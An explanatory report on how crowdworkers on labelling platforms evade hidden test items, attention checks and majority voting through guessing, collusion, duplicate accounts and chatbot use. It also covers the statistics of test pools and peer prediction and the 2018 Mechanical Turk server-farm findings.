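# How crowdworkers evade hidden test items and collude on labelling platforms

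## How labelling platforms hire, pay and check workers

Data labelling means attaching answers to raw material, such as naming the object in a photograph or choosing the better of two chatbot responses, to train or test computer systems. Companies and universities buy much of this work online as small tasks done by crowdworkers, who are usually paid per task or per hour. The requester is the company or researcher who posts and pays for the tasks, and the labelling platform is the website that connects requesters with crowdworkers. Requesters rarely meet the people they pay, so they check their work, very often by hiding items with known answers among the real ones. Some crowdworkers evade these checks, alone or in groups, and their answers end up in research datasets and AI training data.

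The best-known platform, Amazon Mechanical Turk, opened in late 2005. Kauffman (2026), who relied on it as a full-time job, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that more than 500,000 workers had at one time signed up. It closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to its *Closure FAQs* (2026). Platforms still in business include Appen and Toloka, which handle general labelling, and Prolific, which recruits people for academic studies. Another is Outlier, where the data company Scale AI has freelancers rank and improve the output of AI models.

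### One job from posting to payment

A requester starts by splitting the material into items. Amazon Mechanical Turk's documentation gave the example of 10,000 images that become 10,000 tasks, which hundreds of people can work on at once. The requester sets the pay, decides who may take the job (for example, by location or past record) and chooses how many workers answer each item.

Requesters check workers with test items, which are items with known answers hidden among ordinary ones. They also call these gold questions or honeypots, and the full set from which a job draws is its test pool. On Appen, the requester creates test items by picking some of the uploaded items and writing in the correct answer and a reason for it, according to Appen's *Guide to: Test Questions in Quality Flow*. A worker new to the job first takes a quiz made up only of test items. Appen's *Test Question Enabling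 and Quiz Mode* states that anyone who fails gets no pay and can never work on that job. Those who pass receive pages of real work, with one test item on each page of up to 19 items.

The platform keeps a running score of each worker's answers to test items. In an example from Toloka's documentation, the software first computes the score after seven test items, uses the ten most recent answers, and bars anyone below 75%, so three wrong answers out of ten are enough to bar a worker. According to Appen's *Quality Management*, when a worker falls below the minimum score, the platform throws out all of that worker's answers and has someone else redo the items.

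Workers are paid after they submit their work, and only if it is approved. On Mechanical Turk, the requester had a set period to approve or reject each submission. If the requester did neither, the system approved the work automatically. The Dutch research organisation SOMO reported in 2026 that pay that depends on the client's verdict is still common on crowdwork platforms. Outlier pays weekly, by the hour or by the task, according to its *Frequently asked questions*.

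### What each check takes for granted

Requesters can check people before, during and after a task. *On the state of reporting in crowdsourcing experiments* (2021) bases this division on interviews with people who design crowdsourcing tasks, some of whom named quality control among their biggest worries. Every check assumes something about the worker, and workers can evade it when that assumption is wrong.

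An entry test like Appen's quiz works if the person who passes it also does the job and keeps up the same effort afterwards.

Requesters use hidden test items to check crowdworkers after they have been admitted. If a worker gets 90% of the test items right, the requester infers that about 90% of the worker's other answers are right too. This inference holds only while the worker treats both kinds of item alike, which in practice means not knowing which is which. Toloka's *How to check Tolokers* advises requesters to make at least 1% of all items test items. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) reports on a study in which crowdworkers judged whether descriptions fitted images, with three test items in every series of 58. One test item paired "A very tall sailboat" with a picture of a woman in a white dress. The researchers wrote 11,290 different test items so that workers could not simply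 memorise them.

The main weakness of test items is the size of the pool. When it is small, items recur and workers flag them, as *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) notes from earlier research. Appen shows each test item to a given worker only once, but all workers on a job draw on the same pool. In one of Appen's own examples, a job has 15 test items and shows ten items per page. The quiz uses ten of the test items, and the remaining five last the worker five pages. By default, workers also see the correct answer and the reason for it after answering a test item, because Appen intends test items to train workers as well as check their work. A requester who worries that workers are sharing test items can turn this feedback off, but workers then lose the training it provides.

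An attention check is an item with open instructions to give a particular answer, such as clicking "Strongly disagree", to test whether the worker is reading. Prolific's *Why do you need checks in your study?* also allows absurd statements that only an inattentive person would endorse. In studies of five minutes or more, a researcher may refuse payment only after the worker fails two checks. Attention checks are based on the assumption that someone who reads the check also reads everything else.

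Redundancy means giving the same item to several workers and combining their answers, often by majority vote. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018) points out that this method assumes most workers are reliable. It also works best when their mistakes are independent. Suppose three people each answer a yes-or-no item correctly 80% of the time. If they work separately, the majority is right in about 90% of cases. If two of them share one answer, that answer always wins the vote, so the requester has paid for three answers but accuracy falls to 80%, the same as for one worker.

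Human reviewers grade finished work, though they are not always better judges of it than the person who did it. In *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study of US data workers by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, a business specialist who had worked for Outlier recalled a reviewer without a business background marking down a response. Managers advised skipping the appeal and doing more tasks to raise the average score.

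A worker's approval rating is the share of their past submissions that requesters accepted. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) admitted only Prolific workers with ratings of 95 to 100%, and still added four test items of its own. A high rating is informative if earlier requesters looked at the work (Mechanical Turk counted work as approved if the requester did not respond) and if the account still belongs to the person who earned the rating.

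### Preference items, and what developers do with them

In a preference task, the worker reads a prompt and two AI responses and picks the better one. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) gave 90 people on Prolific nine such comparisons each and asked them to choose the safer response. One ordinary item was the question "Are there any workarounds to avoid paying for copyrighted material?" The first response simply said no, while the second said yes and suggested options such as public-domain works. In one of the two test items, a user asked how to make an ex feel bad through social media. The first response advised against it and suggested talking to friends or a therapist, while the second recommended hurtful comments. The two items look alike on the screen and differ only in that the researchers had chosen the test item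 beforehand as a case with a near-certain answer, here the first response.

Half of the participants saw the test items with an added sentence that turned them into attention checks. In the item about the ex, the sentence told participants to select the second response. A participant who compared the two responses for safety but overlooked that instruction would have failed.

Records of such choices are preference data, and AI developers use them to train a reward model, a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Developers usually relate scores to choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which predicts that a person will prefer a response scoring d points more than another with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). Equal scores give 50%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The developers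 then use the reward model to score another model's responses and train that model towards higher scores, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Liu and colleagues multiply d by the worker's effort, a number between 0 and 1. At an effort of one half, a two-point lead gives 73% instead of 88%. At zero, the probability is always 50%, as when a worker clicks at random or answers without reading the item.

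Preference questions often have no correct answer, unlike a request to label a photograph of a cat. Liu and colleagues consider some comparisons undecidable, such as one between two long, competent answers to a question about the history of the bed. One reader may like a detailed answer that another finds too wordy, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes, and neither has made a mistake. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often answer such questions without holding any opinion, or make one up based on how the question looks. Requesters can still compare workers with one another or with labels that the designers wrote, both options listed in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026). But when honest people are evenly split on an item, neither comparison can distinguish a thoughtful answer from a random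 one. Test items for preference work therefore have to be comparisons with a clear answer.

### Why shortcuts pay

Online platforms usually pay by the task, according to Fairwork (2025), a research project at Oxford and the WZB Berlin Social Science Center that rates working conditions. A worker who gets 10 cents an item and spends 30 seconds on each would earn $12 an hour. Reading less carefully and finishing each item in 15 seconds would raise that to $24, if the work still passed the checks. Time limits also encourage rushing. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, more than half of the data workers whose job had an official estimated time per task found it often too short for accurate work, and a former Outlier worker described tasks that expired unpaid when the timer ran out.

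Fairwork (2022) found that platform workers spent more than 8.5 hours a week on unpaid activities, including searching for tasks and taking qualification tests. In a 2025 survey of 160 people by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 53% were not paid for the tests that qualified them for a job. Respondents were recruited through social media and worker networks, so the sample is not random. Appen reduced its unpaid assessments at some point between Fairwork's 2023 and 2025 reports. Workers who have just spent an hour on unpaid screening have a reason to want the answers next time, or a second account if the first one fails.

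Workers also risk losing their accounts. On Mechanical Turk, a rejection cost the worker the pay for that task and lowered their approval rating, which could shut them out of later studies, as the research-services company CloudResearch warned requesters. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 31% of respondents had been suspended, and 88% of those earned nothing during the suspension. Only 14% thought the rules for staying in good standing were completely clear. Penalties of this size discourage sloppy work, but they also make it useful, even for careful workers, to know which items are used to assess them.

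### Five practices, and the line between error and deceit

The evidence on evasion concerns five practices:

- Recognising test items: the worker works out which items are tests and takes care over those alone.
- Sharing answers: workers pass test items or answers to each other when the requester expects independent work. This is one form of collusion, which also covers any other coordination of answers.
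- Duplicate or rented accounts: one person or group runs several accounts, or works through an account that someone else registered, usually for a share of the pay.
- Bots: a program submits answers and no person reads the items.
- Language-model use: the worker has an AI system that produces text, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, write or choose the answer.

Outlier's *Community Guidelines* forbid outside help, bots, multiple accounts, selling accounts and sharing project content. Toloka punishes workers who open a second account with a permanent ban and the loss of their earnings. Accounts are still traded. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, reporters joined a WhatsApp group whose organiser claimed to have verified Outlier accounts from the United States, Canada and the Philippines. Prolific considers fully automated participants extremely rare on platforms that verify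 identity. The most common AI use it sees is a real person getting help from a chatbot.

A wrong answer alone is weak evidence of cheating. Some wrong answers are honest errors, and the fault may be the requester's. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Approving and rejecting work* told requesters to reject only submissions that clearly involved no effort, and called it inappropriate to penalise people for unclear instructions. Test items can also be wrong. Appen lets workers contest them, and if the requester corrects one, the platform recalculates the scores and readmits workers who had failed because of it. One AI fact-checker in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity study, who sees the instructions daily, guessed that poor instructions cause 75% of all bad work.

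Carelessness is a lack of effort, ranging from skimming, which Prolific regards as normal and often harmless, to random clicking. Deceit requires intending to make the requester believe something false, such as that two accounts belong to two people, or that the worker wrote a text that a language model produced. Error, carelessness and deceit leave different traces in a platform's records. Error and carelessness lower a worker's score on test items, but a worker who has learned to recognise those items answers them correctly and gets the same score as a careful worker.

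## What theory says hidden test items can catch

Whether a worker passes a set of hidden test items depends partly on luck. Suppose each item has two possible answers, as in a preference comparison, and the pass mark is 8 out of 10. (Toloka's example rule, which bars anyone who scores below 75% on ten test items, is equivalent.) A random clicker gets each item right half the time and passes about 5.5% of the time. A worker who judges half the items perfectly and guesses the rest gets 75% right on average and passes about 53% of the time. With a pass mark of 16 out of 20, these chances fall to about 0.6% and 41%.

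The table gives the chance of passing for four workers. "Reading" an item here means getting it right.

| Worker | Average score | 8 of 10 | 16 of 20 | 80 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses every item | 50% | 5.5% | 0.6% | almost 0 |
| Reads half, guesses the rest | 75% | 53% | 41% | 15% |
| Reads 70%, guesses the rest | 85% | 82% | 83% | 93% |
| Tries on every item, errs on 10% | 90% | 93% | 96% | 99.9% |

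Tests catch idle workers more reliably than workers who make a partial effort, because an idle worker's average score is much further below the pass mark. A worker who clicks at random averages 30 percentage points below it, a gap that luck rarely closes. A worker who reads half the items averages only 5 points below, which is less than scores on a short test typically vary by chance. A worker who reads 60% of the items averages 80%, the pass mark, and so passes at least half the time, however many test items the requester uses.

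A stricter pass mark catches more careless workers but also fails more careful ones. At 9 out of 10, the worker who reads half the items passes only 24% of the time, but the careful worker who errs on 10% of items fails 26% of the time. Repeating the test has a similar drawback. If workers had to pass five separate sets of ten items at the old mark of 8 out of 10, only 4% of the half-readers would pass all five, but 30% of the careful workers would fail at least one. Items with more options are harder to guess, though preference comparisons usually have only two. With four options, the half-reader scores at least 8 out of 10 about 21% of the time.

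### Workers who aim for the pass mark

The workers in the table have fixed habits, whereas Liu and colleagues study a worker who knows the rules and chooses how hard to work. They use a principal-agent model, the standard way for economists to describe hiring someone whose effort the employer cannot see. Here, the company sees only the worker's answers. It first announces a contract that offers base pay, plus a bonus if the worker's effort, as estimated from n test items, reaches a pass mark. The worker then weighs the chance of the bonus against the extra effort and decides how hard to work.

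If effort stayed fixed at a level above the pass mark, the risk of an unlucky fail would shrink exponentially as the company added test items. The careful worker in the table fails 7% of the time with ten test items and 0.1% of the time with a hundred. But a strategic worker can respond by doing less, because more test items make it safer to aim close to the pass mark. Someone who reads 70% of the items passes 82% of the time with ten test items, 93% with a hundred, and practically always with a thousand. Reading everything would raise that worker's chance of the bonus by up to 18 percentage points with ten test items, but by practically nothing with a thousand. With a thousand, the worker could even drop to reading 65% of the items and still pass about 98% of the time.

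The company can respond by moving the pass mark up towards the effort it wants. The worker then stays close to the mark, so the result remains uncertain. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is the chance of passing multiplied by the chance of failing. Liu and colleagues prove that, with a suitable contract, the company can get the effort it wants while this variance shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of test items. They also construct a case in which no pass-mark bonus makes the variance shrink faster. At this rate, going from 10 to 100 test items divides the variance by about 4.5. If the variance shrank exponentially instead, it would fall from 0.1 with 10 test items to one ten-billionth with 100.

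This uncertainty costs the company money, because a worker who dislikes risk wants higher pay to accept it. The company's loss, relative to one that could observe effort directly, shrinks at the same slow rate. Liu and colleagues recommend a few tens of test items, up to about a hundred.

The theorem assumes a single risk-averse worker who can choose any level of effort on a continuous range and finds each further increase harder than the last. It also assumes that, at a given level of effort, the worker's answers to the test items are independent of one another. The worker must make the same effort on test items as on ordinary ones, which is why Liu and colleagues want test items that look like the rest and have near-certain answers. If the worker were not risk-averse and cared only about average pay, a single test item would be enough. The model leaves out workers who recognise test items,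 run several accounts or share answers, though Liu and colleagues mention collusion as a known weakness of test items.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper with four of the same researchers, describes the half-reader as a worker who judges a share η of the items carefully and flips a coin on the rest. It cites earlier work showing that if workers could choose only between a few fixed levels of effort, such as full work and none, a pass-mark bonus would close the gap to the ideal exponentially fast. Once η can take any value, the gap closes at the slow rate again. The paper finds that pay in proportion to measured quality does better, with a loss that shrinks as 1/n. Under such a contract, the worker has no pass mark to aim at and earns a little more for each further bit of care.

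η is harder to measure with preference data, because careful people can disagree. Suppose the company compares a worker's choices with an expert's, on items where 70% of careful people, including experts, prefer the first response. A fully careful worker agrees with the expert 58% of the time and a half-reader 54%. On items where 95% of people agree, the figures are about 90% and 70%. Using three real preference datasets, the companion paper estimates that a company would have to check between 100 and 500 of a worker's answers to tell good work from slack work with reasonable confidence. That estimate is optimistic, because it assumes the checker knows exactly how people's preferences divide on every item. In a fourth dataset, where most comparisons were clear, far fewer checks were enough. If a worker labels 1,000 items a week and several hundred need checking, it is almost as sensible to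 have the experts do the labelling.

The researchers' alternative is to give the worker some items twice and check whether the answers match. This check needs no expert time and is not affected by differences of taste between worker and expert. It would not expose a worker who always picks the longer response, since that rule gives the same answer both times.

### Copying from an accurate assistant

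Workers who don't read the items can now accept an AI system's suggested answers instead of guessing. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) consider a worker whose screen already shows these suggestions. If the AI is wrong on 5% of items, a worker who accepts every suggestion is right 95% of the time and has about a 99% chance of passing a test that requires at least 8 correct answers out of 10.

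Effort then changes the outcome only on the few items where the AI is wrong. Suppose checking a suggestion costs the worker 2 cents' worth of effort and catches every error. To make checking worthwhile, a requester who pays for correct answers must offer 40 cents for each one if the AI's error rate is 5%, and $2 if it is 1%. Yin and colleagues prove that when payment rises linearly with accuracy and the worker is indifferent to risk, the payment needed to sustain effort grows at least in proportion to one over the AI's error rate. More elaborate rules, including bonuses based on test items, may slow the growth, but the payment still rises without limit as the AI improves.

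Their remedy is to deliberately make the AI's suggestion wrong on a small share of items and pay a bonus for correcting it. If 5% of items carry a planted error, a 40-cent bonus on those items gives the worker the same reason to check, at an average cost of 2 cents per item. That cost doesn't change as the AI becomes more accurate. This works only if the requester controls the AI. If workers use their own chatbot, the requester can only look for items that the chatbot gets wrong, and those may be unlike the rest of the job. The planted errors must also resemble the AI's natural mistakes, or workers will learn to spot them.

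### How large the test pool has to be

A requester who wants many test answers from each worker soon runs short of test items. A job of 10,000 items with three labels each needs 30,000 ordinary answers. If test items fill 5% of all slots, the job has about 31,580 slots, of which 1,580 are tests. With a pool of 100 test items, each one has to appear about 16 times. To show each one only three times, the requester needs a pool of about 526.

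The share of tests also determines how much the requester learns about each person. At 5%, a worker sees ten test items in 200 slots and needs 2,000 slots to see a hundred. If each worker completed 2,000 slots, sixteen workers could finish the whole job, and each would see every item in a pool of 100 test items. Raising the share to 10% yields test answers twice as fast, but items from the same pool would also repeat more often. The job would then have about 3,330 test slots, and the requester would need roughly 1,110 test items to keep each one to three appearances.

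At 10 cents an answer, the 1,580 test slots add $158 to a labelling bill of $3,000. Writing the test items can cost more. If an expert needs two minutes per item, a pool of 100 takes a little over three hours and a pool of 526 takes more than 17. A small pool therefore saves the most money where expert time is expensive, as in medical or legal labelling.

*Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) showed that colluding workers can infer which items are tests when a requester reuses a small pool of them.

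When workers can recognise test items, their test scores no longer predict their accuracy on ordinary items. A worker who recognises 60% of the test items, answers those correctly and guesses everything else averages 80% on the tests. So does an honest worker who reads 60% of all items and guesses the rest. On ordinary items, the honest worker is right 80% of the time and the other worker 50%. Adding test items would make the 80% estimate more precise but would not distinguish the two workers.

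### What a shared wrong answer does to a majority vote

Requesters who give each item to several workers have no test pool to protect, but they rely on the workers making mistakes independently. Suppose a share c of the workers collude by giving the same wrong answer to an item, everyone else is right, and the platform picks three workers at random. The wrong answer wins a majority vote if at least two of the three are colluding, which happens with probability 3c²(1−c) + c³. That is 2.8% when c is 0.1 and 21.6% when c is 0.3.

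Independent random clickers do less harm than colluders, partly because they are right half the time on a two-option item. If 30% of workers clicked at random on such an item, the majority would be wrong about 6% of the time. If the colluders' shared answer were also a guess, right on half the items, the majority would still be wrong on about 11% of them, because independent errors often cancel out in a vote and shared errors add up.

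Buying more labels is an expensive defence. With five workers per item instead of three, the shared wrong answer still wins 16% of the time at c = 0.3, and the requester pays for 20,000 extra labels on a 10,000-item job. The formula also assumes that colluders label the same item only by chance. If they can choose their items, or if one person runs several accounts, colluding accounts will label the same item more often and win more votes.

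Collusion can also lower honest workers' ratings. At c = 0.3, an honest worker faces two colluders on 9% of such items and is outvoted. A requester who rates workers by how often they agree with the majority would count those correct answers as errors.

### Paying workers for agreement

Test items need known answers, and for many judgements nobody has them. Peer prediction tries to avoid this need by scoring workers on how informative their answers are about other workers' answers. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposed it for cases such as product reviews, where there may be no objective outcome to compare a review with.

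Simply rewarding agreement does not work, as one of their examples shows. In it, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and reviewers have a good experience with 85% of good products and 45% of bad ones. After a bad experience, a reviewer should still expect a 54% chance that the next reviewer will have a good one. If matching answers earn the reward, the reviewer does best by reporting a good experience.

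Miller and colleagues solve this by turning each report into a forecast. The platform uses a reviewer's report to calculate how likely another reviewer is to report a good or bad experience, then pays the first reviewer according to how well that forecast fits the other's actual report. In the example, the score is the logarithm of the forecast probability of what the other reviewer reported. After a bad experience, an honest report earns −0.69 on average and a lie earns −0.75. The platform can add a constant to make the payments positive. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that no reviewer gains by lying as long as the others are honest.

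Honest reporting is not the only equilibrium. If all the reviewers report a good experience every time, without trying the product, each scores about −0.34, while honest reviewers average about −0.63. Nobody gains by being the first to tell the truth. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) notes that dishonest equilibria in the original method often pay more than the truthful one. *Learning to Incentivize* (2016) gives the same warning about schemes that pay for matching answers. Miller and colleagues recognized the danger and suggested randomly choosing which reviewers' reports to compare after the reports are in, and funding each reviewer's reward from the others' so that a group of colluders could not all earn more, though colluders would still save themselves the work.

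Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, designed a version for crowdwork, where people form an opinion only because someone pays them to. Their method compares two workers who label the same item. Each earns 1 if they agree, minus the probability that they would agree by chance, which is calculated from how often each worker gives each answer on other items. Two workers who always answer "good" agree every time, but their expected agreement is also 1, so they earn nothing. Workers who flip coins also earn nothing on average. If half the items are good and two careful workers are each right 90% of the time, they agree on 82% of items. Their expected agreement is 50%, so each earns an average of 0.32 per item. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that full effort and honest answers form the best-paid equilibrium, but their model assumes that workers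 do not know whose answers the platform will compare with theirs, and so cannot collude.

Suppose everyone on a preference task picks the longer response, and the longer one comes first in half the pairs. They agree on every item, while the expected agreement is only 50%, so each earns 0.50 per item, compared with 0.32 for careful work. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) prove a general version of this in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*. For every scoring rule that uses only the workers' reports and needs no advance knowledge of how the answers are distributed, there are situations in which all workers do better by reporting something effortless that they can all see, such as an essay's length or formatting. The rule cannot distinguish that shared signal from the judgement the requester wants.

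The proof shows that such situations exist, but not how often workers end up in them. Gao and colleagues report that people answered truthfully in some experiments and settled on uninformative answers in another. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* that chatbots make the problem more pressing, because they give workers on any topic an easy answer that others are likely to share. The paper proposes an adjusted method.

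Known answers therefore remain valuable, though researchers disagree about how many a requester needs. Dasgupta and Ghosh dismiss test items and random checks as too wasteful at the scale required to motivate workers, but give no formal proof. Gao and colleagues compare two ways of using a limited supply of trusted answers. The first combines random checks with peer prediction. The second uses checks alone, paying according to the trusted answer on checked items and a flat amount on the rest. They prove that checks alone need no more trusted answers than the combination does, for all the peer-prediction methods of this type that they know of. Checks alone also give a stronger guarantee, that honest effort is each worker's best choice whatever the others do. If a worker values the effort of careful work at 5 cents an item, and that work raises the expected reward on a checked item by 50 cents,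 checking 10% of items is enough. A combined scheme would also have to give each worker a reason to depart from whatever the group had settled on.

The proof leaves out the cost of rewards, which suits its main example, students who earn marks for grading one another. In paid work, the requester can choose between more checks and larger rewards. With random checks, unlike a fixed test pool, the requester can pick the items after the workers have answered, so there are no test items for workers to recognise. In the 10,000-item job, an expert who labelled 500 ordinary items afterwards could check 1,500 answers, nearly as many as the 1,580 test slots provide. The expert's answers still have to be better evidence of quality than whatever workers can see at a glance.

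## What submitted answers and account records show

Some real workers, not just modelled ones, read some items and guess the rest. Vuurens, de Vries and Eickhoff (2011), in *How Much Spam Can You Take?*, paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk 5 cents a task to judge how relevant web pages were to search queries. Thirty-three workers gave 850 five-point ratings of 100 query-page pairs. The researchers compared each rating with the majority's rating of the same pair and sorted the workers by hand.

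| Type of worker | Workers | Average agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 18 | 75% |
| Honest but imprecise | 2 | 45% |
| Guesses most items, answers a few properly | 3 | 52% |
| Mostly repeats one or two labels | 3 | 35% |
| Guesses throughout | 7 | 20% |

The seven who guessed throughout scored exactly at chance for five labels. They tended to avoid the ends of the scale, which limits how wrong a guess can be. Vuurens and colleagues suspected that the three partial guessers took care when an item was easy or when they expected a check. The partial guessers' score of 52% fits that suspicion, since someone who rated 58% of the pairs as well as the careful group and guessed the rest would score the same. But the average worker gave only 26 ratings, so luck could easily move a score by 10 points either way. An honest person who found the job hard might also score 52%.

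To separate honest mistakes from guesses, the researchers looked at how far each rating was from the majority's. Careful people who erred usually chose a neighbouring label, such as 4 instead of 5, while guessers missed by more. Software that looked for large misses and repeated patterns rejected 13 workers, the same number the researchers had classed as spammers by hand. The rejected workers agreed with the majority 31% of the time, and the other 20 workers agreed with it 72% of the time. This is a weak test of the software, because the researchers had used the same 33 people to work out how spammers behave. Like majority voting, the method works only if most workers are honest.

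A worker can pass every check and still hand in useless work. In *Understanding Malicious Behavior in Crowdsourcing Platforms*, Gadiraju, Kawase and colleagues (2015) gave a 34-question survey to 1,000 workers on the labelling platform CrowdFlower. They left most of the platform's own quality controls off to avoid discouraging cheating, and paid everyone 20 cents. The survey asked about jobs the workers had recently done and included two attention checks, and 432 people failed at least one. Of the 568 who passed both, 335 answered everything else properly and the other 41% gave at least some flawed answers.

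Five experts then read the answers of the 665 people who had failed a check or given flawed answers. Among the 233 who had passed the checks, about 65% had broken an instruction, such as by giving fewer than the five keywords requested. More than 20%, or about 50 people, were what the researchers call smart deceivers, who followed the required format but entered nonsense. Asked for keywords describing the tasks they liked, some wrote "one, two, three". Smart deceivers made up around 13% of all 665, which means many of them had failed an attention check despite their precautions.

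The experts also found people who followed the instructions and gave valid answers but failed an attention check. They made up a little over 6% of the group, or roughly 40 people, and on average they spent longer on the survey than any other type of worker who failed. A requester who rejected everyone with a failed check would have discarded their valid answers. Gadiraju and colleagues caution that nobody can tell what a worker intended from the answers alone, and this applies to the deceivers as much as to the workers who failed honestly.

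About half of the 665 gave an acceptable answer to the first open question. Their first bad answer came most often at the second or the fourth. The first question asked only for the title of a past job, whereas the next two asked for a description and keywords, so some people may have stopped trying when they had to write more. The researchers did not vary the order of the questions, so they could not tell whether the extra effort or fatigue was responsible. Either way, a short quiz at the start of the job would have tested many of these workers while they were still giving acceptable answers.

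### Matching answers

Workers who share answers make the same mistakes on the same items. Vuurens and colleagues report no copying between workers, but their dataset was so small that it could hardly have revealed any. With 26 ratings each across 100 pairs, two workers would have had only about seven pairs in common. If one had copied all seven answers from a careful worker, they would have shared about two wrong answers. Honest workers can easily share two mistakes, because some pages are hard for everyone to judge.

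Workers' answers can also match without any contact between them. Two people who habitually choose the middle label agree on nearly every item, and Vuurens and colleagues point out that such workers may support one another's wrong answers in the majority vote. Giving workers the items in different orders does little to prevent this if they never look at the items.

Workers can produce identical text innocently, or at least without colluding, although it seems more incriminating. Some of Gadiraju and colleagues' participants pasted the survey's title into several unrelated answers. *Data Quality in Online Crowdsourced Surveys* describes a health survey run on three platforms, in which several Mechanical Turk participants submitted the same passages from the consent form shown to everyone. Neither case is direct evidence that labellers copied from one another.

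### The bot scare of 2018

Researchers began scrutinising account records in the summer of 2018, when they noticed a sudden rise in bad survey answers from Mechanical Turk. People answered open questions with "NICE" or "good study", and many of these replies seemed to come from the same few places. A rumour spread that bots were filling in the surveys.

Researchers estimated locations from network addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. Survey software records the address each response comes from, and a lookup service supplies an estimated latitude and longitude and the name of the internet provider. The researchers then counted coordinates that appeared more than once.

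The accounting researchers Dennis, Goodson and Pearson expected respondents' internet providers to be well-known companies such as Verizon and AT&T, but found names like "Joe's Data Center" and "ColoCrossing", according to the University of Kentucky's *MTurk Research UK's Gatton College Faculty Making Waves*. These were server farms, buildings full of computers that customers can rent and use from anywhere. Someone who connects to a survey through a rented machine, called a virtual private server, shows the survey that machine's address instead of their own. A worker in another country can therefore take a survey meant for Americans. Dennis, Goodson and Pearson (2018), in *Online Worker Fraud and Evolving Threats to the Integrity of MTurk Data*, found "alarming proportions" of people using these servers in the samples for two separate studies. These people had passed a set of standard screening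 methods and gave very poor answers.

A team of political scientists looked up the IP addresses of 24,610 respondents to 37 Mechanical Turk surveys it had run since 2013. Every survey had been restricted to workers in the United States with approval ratings of at least 95%. In the summer and autumn of 2018, about 20% of responses came through a server or from a foreign address. The figure had already been above 15% in April 2015, before bots became a concern.

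Another team collected 2,000 responses in August 2018 and checked them for suspicious IP addresses. About 16% of responses came from addresses on public blacklists of those linked to spam, hacking or disguised traffic. About 6% came from abroad, and about 5% shared an address with another response to the same survey. These groups overlapped, and together they made up around 20% of the sample. The researchers thought that most shared addresses belonged to people who took the survey several times through duplicate accounts. That is plausible, since the survey paid for each completion, but two housemates who each took the survey once would also share an address.

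The count depends on the lookup service. When the first team compared services, the blacklist that the second team had used classified 11.5% of respondents differently from the service the first team preferred. The blacklist flagged some ordinary home connections, including ones from Comcast and AT&T, and missed some companies that rent out servers. A figure such as 16% therefore partly reflects what the blacklist was built to find.

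People who masked their IP addresses gave bad answers more often, though the link was weaker than feared. In a survey of 576 people, the political scientists used five checks that were hard to recognise as checks, such as asking for a birth year early on and an age at the end. At least one check flagged 3% of people with ordinary American addresses, 24% of those using a server to mask theirs, and 32% of those with undisguised foreign addresses. The roughly three-quarters of server users who passed all five checks may have included Americans who wanted privacy and foreign workers who answered well enough.

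In a larger survey with two attention checks, 27% of those who finished had suspicious addresses. Removing everyone who failed either check reduced this only to 17%. In the smaller survey, server users spent an average of 135 seconds on four questions about American politics, compared with 30 seconds for ordinary respondents, yet got slightly fewer right. The researchers took the extra time as a sign that server users were looking up answers, against the instructions.

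Bad responses dilute an experiment's result. If a fifth of the participants ignore what the experimenter shows them, the measured difference between two groups shrinks by about a fifth. In the 576-person survey, where 17% of respondents had suspicious addresses, including them made the effects about 13% smaller. Ryan (2020), in *Fraudulent responses on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, sums up the early research with a range of 10 to 30%. He describes the people responsible as mostly foreign respondents clicking through as fast as they could. However, in the August 2018 sample of 2,000, responses from suspicious addresses took almost three minutes longer than the rest. This does not fit his description well, and it means a check for speeding would have missed most of them.

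### Who the suspected bots were

In *After the Bot Scare*, Moss and Litman tested directly whether suspected bots were people. Both worked for CloudResearch, a research-services company that had just introduced tools for blocking server farms. Its database of more than 15 million completed tasks contained about sixty server-farm locations. Moss and Litman identified 560 workers who had submitted more than 80% of their work through these locations and invited them to take a survey that paid $2. More than 140 took part within a day. For comparison, the researchers recruited 100 workers whose locations had raised no suspicion.

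Two tests checked for automated responses. The first was a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. The second was an extra answer box that people could not see but an automated form-filler would complete. Every participant in both groups passed both tests.

The next questions were meant to identify people from outside the United States. Respondents had to name an eggplant from a picture, and 89% of the server-farm group wrote "brinjal", the usual word in Indian English, while 95% of the comparison group wrote "eggplant". Most of the server-farm group also failed a four-question English test that nearly everyone in the comparison group passed. The server-farm workers took almost twice as long to complete the survey. Moss and Litman suggest that they read English slowly and worked on several tasks at once.

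A single coder counted nonsense replies by sorting each answer to an open question into one of five grades, from irrelevant or pasted text to faultless English. The coder spoke Hindi as well as English and could make out some answers that someone who spoke only English would have graded as gibberish. More than 90% of the server-farm group's answers were ungrammatical and of low quality. Results can vary greatly with the method of counting. In the health survey on three platforms, three human raters agreed closely on which open answers to reject, scoring 0.87 to 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but their agreement with software that looked for near-identical replies was only 0.05.

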